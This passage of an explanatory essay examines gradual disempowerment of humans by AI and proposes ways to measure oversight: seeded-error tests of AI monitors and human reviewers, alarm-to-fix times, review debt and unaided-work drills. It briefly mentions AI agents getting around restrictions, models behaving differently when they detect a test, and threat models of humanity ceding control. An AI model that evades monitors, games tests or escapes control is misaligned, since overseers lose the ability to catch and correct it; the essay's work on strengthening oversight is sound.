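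A society that had failed to regain control after 50 years might still regain it later. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why every way of regaining control would continue to fail. Kulveit and colleagues begin to explain this by suggesting that people might depend on AI-run systems for food and income, while automated police could predict and suppress protests before they had any effect. These conditions would make recovery very difficult, but they do not rule out a split among the people in charge, a failure of the automated systems, or help from another country.

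Risk assessments can also make the opposite mistake of counting only disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of an existential outcome in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with a catastrophe) + P(outcome without one)

Gradual disempowerment could belong to the second part, because people might lose control without a war, an epidemic or a collapse. Assessors who start by asking which disasters AI could cause leave that part out.

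Another reason for caution is that the argument depends on five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 3 per cent. People who disagree modestly about each premise can therefore reach very different views of the whole argument.

### Which premises have evidence

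The practical cases support the premise about competition most. The Finnish accounting firm wanted to automate again because its profit margins were thin, and HMRC gave up its right to compare prices in return for immediate savings. But competition doesn't always determine what organizations do. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks despite competition from rivals, and Stanford's endoscopy unit stopped using an AI system that had not helped.

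Partial evidence suggests that AI reduces the need for people. Employment of young workers has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, though researchers disagree about how much of this AI has caused. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents do much of the research, but people still set its direction and approve the main decisions. The economy is still a long way from being able to do without most workers.

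The cases also show that people can lose an ability without noticing, which makes it more plausible that they would react late. But they give little support to the premise that people could not reverse the change, since most of the organisations that had to do without a system or supplier found a way to carry on.

But many of them had help. The Finnish firm hired consultants, HMRC took on its suppliers' staff, some of Norsk Hydro's plants called on pensioners, and the Pentagon bought other AI models. A whole society could not hire people from outside who still knew how to do the work, so recovery by one firm or department is weak evidence that a society could recover if every organisation lost the same ability at once.

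No practical case tests whether institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. Rentier states are suggestive, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides their income. No case shows a loss of influence spreading from the economy into culture and government and back. The feedback loop at the Finnish firm was much smaller, running between accountants and their managers.

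### How experts rated the risk

Because there is so little direct evidence, expert opinion is worth considering. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe 24 risks would be over the following five years, but only for risks they said they knew about. Of the 272, 127 (47 per cent) said they had expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

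Loss of human agency did not rank among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which scored 3.44 out of 5. The experts also estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the average estimate stayed above 10 per cent for only five risks. It was between 5 and 10 per cent for the rest, including loss of human agency.

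They were more worried about two risks that play a part in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with current practices | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition to develop and deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | not in the top five for severity | 5–10% |

These figures are not estimates of gradual disempowerment. The survey's definition of lost agency includes feeling disempowered and having weakened thinking, and one expert based part of a rating on suicides linked to reliance on chatbots. A gradual loss might also take much longer than the survey's five-year period. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have found it easier to imagine a catastrophe caused by a weapon than one caused by slow social change.

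The numbers could also be too high. Experts on a risk tend to rate it as more likely than forecasters with good records do, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part in the survey. The survey also counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than a permanent loss of human control.

Individual experts' comments show the concern more clearly than the averages do. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10 per cent with current practices and 5 per cent with precautions, and gave gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another thought people would neglect the problem over the next five years, even though that might be their best opportunity to prevent the worst outcomes. The expert feared that by the end of that period, society might depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find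 out what had gone wrong.

Critch is much more pessimistic than the panel. In a 2024 post quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The survey cannot settle this disagreement because its question covered a shorter period and a much broader range of harm.

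## What the cases share, and which early signs can be measured

If a society could lose control before people noticed, it would help to know which early signs to look for. The practical cases offer some guidance, because in most of them people eventually found out what they could or couldn't do without the system or supplier.

| Case | What people delegated | Ability that weakened | How this came to light | Whether they could do without |
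|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Most flying and navigation | Judging faults, navigating unaided | Simulator tests | Usually, though not always |
| Polish endoscopists | Part of the search for polyps | Possibly noticing polyps | Comparison of work with and without AI | Yes, but perhaps less well |
| Finnish accountants | Fixed-asset calculations | Noticing errors, judging them, doing the work | Questions from clients and the tax office | After about two years, with outside help |
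| Students and programmers | Practice problems and code | Judging and doing the work, which some never learned | Tests without AI | Often less well than people who had practised alone |
| HMRC | Most of its IT | Judging prices, leaving the contract, doing the work | Audits for Parliament | Partly, after years of preparation |
| The Pentagon | Some intelligence analysis and planning | Probably doing the work without AI | A contract dispute | It switched to other AI models in about seven months |
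| Ukrainian electricity companies | Remote control of substations | Very little | A cyberattack | Power was back within six hours |
| Norsk Hydro | Order tracking and some machine control | Doing the work, at some plants | A ransomware attack | Mostly, within weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Much of their AI research and its review | Possibly noticing errors | Figures the companies published | Nobody has tried |

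In most of these cases, the weakness did not show in the results that managers already tracked, because those results reflected the combined performance of people and their system or supplier. It appeared only when something separated the two, such as a simulator test, a cyberattack or a decision to change software.

The cases differ most in how much time people had, from minutes in a cockpit to months or years in an office. They also differ in what people lacked. Some had lost a skill or never learned it, but Norsk Hydro's press operators mainly lacked their customers' orders, and HMRC had signed away some of its right to leave. No single measurement would have revealed all these problems, so an organisation has to test each ability separately.

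### Planting errors to see who notices

A seeded-error test is the most direct way to measure whether people notice mistakes, and American airports have used one for years. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, describes software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Screeners who spot less than a target percentage of them in a month have to retrain. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also sent people through them with prohibited items, in about 6,500 tests a year. By law, a screener who fails such a test can't go back to that task before retraining.

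Clinical laboratories take a similar test. CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services* require each laboratory to join an approved programme that sends it samples with undisclosed contents, and to handle them in the same way as patients' specimens.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same with their agents' work. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the monitors miss 10 per cent of planted errors and pass the rest to people, who miss 20 per cent of what they receive. The share that gets through is

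0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

or 28 per cent. Even perfect reviewers would leave 10 per cent, because they never see what the monitors miss. If people instead checked all the work themselves, and their mistakes had nothing to do with the monitors' mistakes, only 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent, would get through. AI agents produce far too much work for that at the leading companies.

The total miss rate can hide a decline in people's ability. If the monitors improve and miss 4 per cent, while the reviewers get worse and miss 25 per cent of the rest, the total is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25, which is still 28 per cent. A company therefore needs to publish the reviewers' miss rate separately.

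It also needs to plant errors in work the monitors don't cover. OpenAI, for example, monitors most but not all of the settings in which it uses its models. If monitors in the first example covered only 90 per cent of the work, and people saw only what the monitors passed on, the share of errors getting through would rise to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 35 per cent.

Seeded errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors and find 24 real ones in the same work, they are probably catching about 80 per cent of both. That implies about 30 real errors (24 ÷ 0.8), of which reviewers missed about six. This estimate of missed errors is too low if real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones, and the method can't test for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

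Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee. A company could measure this by gradually giving reviewers more agents and noting when they start to miss more planted errors.

### When a rise could be chance

A rising miss rate should worry an organisation, but small tests produce rises by chance. Suppose reviewers miss 12 of 60 planted errors in one quarter and 20 of 60 in the next. Their miss rate has gone from 20 to 33 per cent, which looks alarming. The standard error of the change is

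√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 60) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 29. If the reviewers had not changed at all, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

The organisation would have to plant about 170 errors each quarter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 20 to 33 per cent. Studies of polyp detection need larger samples.

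Starting the test early also makes a decline easier to detect. If the organisation had run the test for three quarters beforehand and reviewers had missed 36 of 180, the same 20 misses out of 60 would be fairly strong evidence of a decline (p ≈ 0.03).

A manager can react before there is statistical proof of a decline. Planting another 60 errors the following month is much better than finding out a year later that the decline was real. But a manager who sees only "20 per cent" and "33 per cent", without a margin of error, may retrain a whole department over a difference that is due to chance. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) says that one of the TSA's testing offices avoids this by requiring a margin of error with every detection rate it reports.

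### People who know they are being tested

People often do better when they know they are being tested. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated the covert tests that TSA staff had been running at their local airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because local airports had trouble keeping the tests secret.

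The agency has since made its tests harder to recognise. According to GAO, inspectors tell an airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round because word spreads. Local testers may not test the airport where they work. A team from headquarters repeats some of the local tests, and a large gap between the two sets of results suggests that the local results are unreliable. In 2017 and 2018 the results for checked baggage consistently met the agency's standard for quality, but those for passenger checkpoints did not.

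Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that the usual tests don't resemble real cases in their packaging or paperwork, so analysts know they are being tested and may take more care. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore mixes realistic invented cases into analysts' regular work (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). It does so in sections from toxicology to fingerprints, in addition to the ordinary yearly tests.

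*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* reports that some laboratories stop all other work when a test sample arrives and recalibrate their instruments before testing it. Others measure the sample several times and report the average, though they would measure a real one only once. New York State's Wadsworth Center tells clinical laboratories to test these samples alongside patients' samples and the same number of times.

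Some people may also cheat once a result has consequences. A Department of Health and Human Services record describes a 1999 dispute in which regulators accused a laboratory of sending its test samples to another laboratory or working on them together. The laboratory denied it.

An office could plant errors without announcing them, but it would have to tell staff that such tests exist, which might make them more careful. The TSA counts this as a benefit, because its false weapons are also meant to keep screeners attentive. But the test may then overstate how many errors people catch when they don't expect planted ones. It may also overstate what AI monitors catch, because AI models can behave differently when they detect a test.

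The person running the test needs a list of every planted error and has to remove each one in time. Otherwise a security hole planted as a test becomes a real one.

Tests can also lapse without anyone meaning to stop them. In 2013 nearly 14 per cent of American airports sent the TSA no results from the false X-ray images. Some had bought new machines that were incompatible with the testing software, so the agency had switched the test off for an extended period. Their screeners went untested while they were still getting used to the new equipment. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport was sending results.

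### Overriding bad advice

Someone who notices that an AI system's proposal is odd still has to judge whether it is wrong. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people and reporting the share that people override.

That number is misleading on its own, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The test also needs sound proposals. Suppose Asha and Ben each override 16 of 20 flawed proposals, but Asha also overrides two of 20 sound ones and Ben overrides 15. Asha can tell good advice from bad, while Ben rejects most proposals whether or not they are sound. The worrying change is a shrinking gap between the share of flawed proposals someone overrides and the share of sound ones. If a person starts to approve more of both, they may simply be paying less attention.

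The grocer could run a small version of this test by asking a friend to slip an order for 400 crates of yoghurt into the agent's drafts, and to cancel it if the grocer doesn't.

Many organisations already record how often people approve an AI system's suggestions, but the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people judge them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and ten of them are bad. A manager who reads them all and rejects the ten bad ones approves 99 per cent, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. If the agent improves and makes only two bad proposals, the careful manager's rate rises to 99.8 per cent. A rising approval rate can therefore mean that the agent has improved, that the manager has stopped reading, or both.

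The time people take over each approval is slightly more informative, since nobody can read a 40-page plan in six seconds. But a long approval time doesn't show that a manager read the plan, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking experts to write down their reasons for a decision, which would give an auditor more to check than a click of approval. They recommend asking for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, to avoid approval fatigue. An organisation that does this would need to make sure people don't ask the AI to write the justification.

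### From alarm to repair

Pistillo and colleagues propose dividing the time people take to stop a problem into three parts: from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. Each part has a different remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the run continued long after a person had responded to the alarm. The time from review to fix made up almost 90 per cent of the total, so raising the alarm sooner would hardly have helped.

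A growing delay in reviewing alarms can mean that the reviewers have too much to do. If 60 alarms a week need attention and the reviewers can handle 50, the queue grows by ten a week. After ten weeks, 100 alarms are waiting and a new one waits two weeks, although the reviewers are working as fast as ever. Pistillo and colleagues think governments could treat a sudden increase in this delay as a sign that they may need to step in.

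Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should record the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it. This measure covers only problems that set off an alarm, and it depends on which event is counted as the first sign. If OpenAI had counted from its July 2026 audit, it would have left out the two months since its engineers first saw unauthorised traffic.

A company can also shorten the delay by letting AI agents handle the alarms, or by having reviewers dismiss them quickly. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately the alarms that AI resolves without a person. To detect hasty dismissals, a company could have someone else re-examine a random sample of closed alarms.

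None of this shows whether anyone has the authority to stop an important system when stopping it is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to name a person with that power and show that someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, they want the organisation to say so. OpenAI could cite its two-week pause in one type of training in July 2026.

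The number of stops is a poor measure because frent stops may mean either that supervisors are vigilant or that the work reaching them is bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed because someone challenged them before a stop was necessary. This count is probably a better sign that dissent has an effect, but a company could inflate it by recording trivial changes.

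### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that AI companies publish two durations, which they call clocks, for each new model generation. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined in advance.

Comparing the time spent on building and checking gives a warning sign rather than a measure of safety, because a short review can be better than a long one. The concern is that building gets much faster while checking doesn't, since a company may then start on its next model before anyone has answered important questions about the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog of unanswered questions "review debt".

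For example, each new model might raise 40 questions, and reviewers might settle only 30 before the company starts training the next. After four models, 40 questions would remain open, and some may concern systems the company has already used to build later ones. The number of open questions seems more useful than the two times, though reviewers need a sensible way to count serious and trivial questions.

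Under the proposal, the company publishes a rule in advance stating what it must finish before taking the next major step. A company that sets the standard after seeing the results can choose one it has already met.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both times "from the day they matter". A company could start the first measurement late, declare the review finished before the reviewers understand the model, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hardest questions. They want an independent supervisor to measure both times, keep the original records, audit a sample of decisions, and publish any change in the counting rules. Without a supervisor, a company could start by publishing the times and its definitions itself.

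Another weakness is that reviewers could finish sooner by handing more of the review to AI. The time to check would then improve while people understood less about the model. A company would need to publish how much of the review people did themselves or run seeded-error tests on the review team.

The two clocks, which Rosenbacke and colleagues put forward in October 2026, are still only a proposal. Some of the measures that Pistillo and colleagues suggest have already had partial trials:

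| Measure | What the company would report | What anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of errors | Share of planted flaws that get past AI monitors and people | Apollo has tested the AI monitors, but nobody has published a test of the human reviewers |
| Time to review and fix | Time from action to alarm, review and fix | OpenAI has published all three times for one incident |
| Level of automation | How independently agents do each type of research task | Anthropic has published overall shares |
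| Agents' resources | Computing power and systems that agents can use without approval | A proposal only |
| Reserved decisions | A list of decisions that only people may make | Anthropic is considering such a requirement |
| Human judgement | Share of flawed proposals that people override | A trial at Anthropic tested a related question, but not real decisions |
| Broken limits | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision | Companies have disclosed some cases of agents getting around other restrictions |

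Pistillo and colleagues want companies to separately identify lines of research in which AI leads every task, because a company-wide average of automation can hide them. The measure of resources helps show what an agent could do with its independence. An agent that can choose its own experiments but has to ask for every hour of computing time is easier to stop than one with thousands of chips at its disposal.

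Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to turn these measures into a common standard, and independent assessors to check what companies report. But none of the measures would show whether a company's researchers could carry on without the agents. A company could catch every planted flaw and stop every dangerous run within minutes, but still have nobody who could do the agents' work.

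### Working without the system

The quality of people's work with an AI system is almost no guide to whether they could manage without it. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time and people accept everything it proposes, their work is 98 per cent correct, whether they would get 90 per cent or 50 per cent right on their own.

To measure unaided performance, an organisation has to give people a sample of realistic work with the system off. It is a warning sign if they do worse than before they had the system, particularly on the hard cases that the system is most likely to leave to them. But results can also fall because the cases have changed, as may have happened in the Polish clinics. If people prepare for the test, their results may overstate how well they would do unprepared.

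Counting the days since each person last did the work unaided is much cheaper. According to GAO, the TSA requires anyone who has not screened passengers or bags for 15 days in a row to retrain before doing it alone again. The retraining depends on how long they were away, and after a long absence it can be as thorough as new recruits' training.

An organisation can also use these records to see whether enough people are still in practice. For example, a claims department might need six people to handle urgent claims by hand. If 15 people had done so in the three months to January, but only seven in the three months to June, the department is close to losing its fallback even if nobody has left. The measure is limited because it counts practice rather than skill, and because the result depends on what the organisation accepts as practice.

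Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system which allocates work could give people some tasks it would otherwise give to AI. The tasks would take slightly longer, but people would stay in practice and the organisation would learn how well they do the work. The system would have to choose these tasks carefully, because people who get only easy ones won't stay ready for hard ones.

Timed drills show whether people can do the work soon enough. The result is easiest to interpret as a ratio:

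R = time needed to restore the work / time people can wait for it

If the grocer needs three weeks to relearn the buying and the milk runs out in two days, R is 21 ÷ 2, or 10.5. If good notes and a list of phone numbers would let the grocer place the orders in one day, R is 0.5. A value above 1 means people can't take over from the system in time, and a value that is below 1 but rising is an early warning. R can rise because people have become slower or because the organisation has less slack, such as a smaller stock of milk.

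R is likely to look lower in a drill than it would be in a real failure. People may prepare for the drill, and they can switch the system back on if anything goes badly wrong. A one-day drill also gives little evidence of whether they could cope for six weeks.

If a supplier provides the system, the organisation can also estimate what leaving would cost and how long it would take. It should do this before each renewal, while it can still negotiate. An estimate that grows faster than the amount of delegated work is a cause for concern. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as when the Pentagon replaced Claude much sooner than one contractor had predicted.

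An organisation can check its estimate by moving one small service and recording what happens. It also needs separate estimates for changing to another supplier and for doing the work itself. The Pentagon's experience helps only with the estimate for changing suppliers.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force six days before that date.

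A summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 is therefore not yet binding as of December 2026.

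One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so the standards bodies could still include a seeded-error test, which Article 14 does not require. A hospital could follow the article closely without learning how many of the system's mistakes its doctors catch, or whether they could work without the system.

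In the United States, California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. These laws require developers of the most advanced AI to produce safety frameworks, transparency reports and safety protocols. Pistillo and colleagues would like companies to use these documents to report on handoff, but they find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require specific information about it. On 16 November 2026 a California government agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated AI research. If the state adopted this, the public would know more about how much companies delegate, but still not how well their staff could take over.

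Several bills in Congress deal mainly with stopping dangerous systems. The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks at the federal level and give the commerce secretary emergency powers, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give such powers to the homeland security secretary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy develop plans for containing dangerous AI and for other contingencies. These powers could help in an emergency, but a government will find it much harder to order a shutdown if hospitals, banks and power companies cannot work without the system. An official deciding whether to order one would need to know how long each of them could operate without it, and Pistillo and colleagues' account of the bills mentions no duty to find out.
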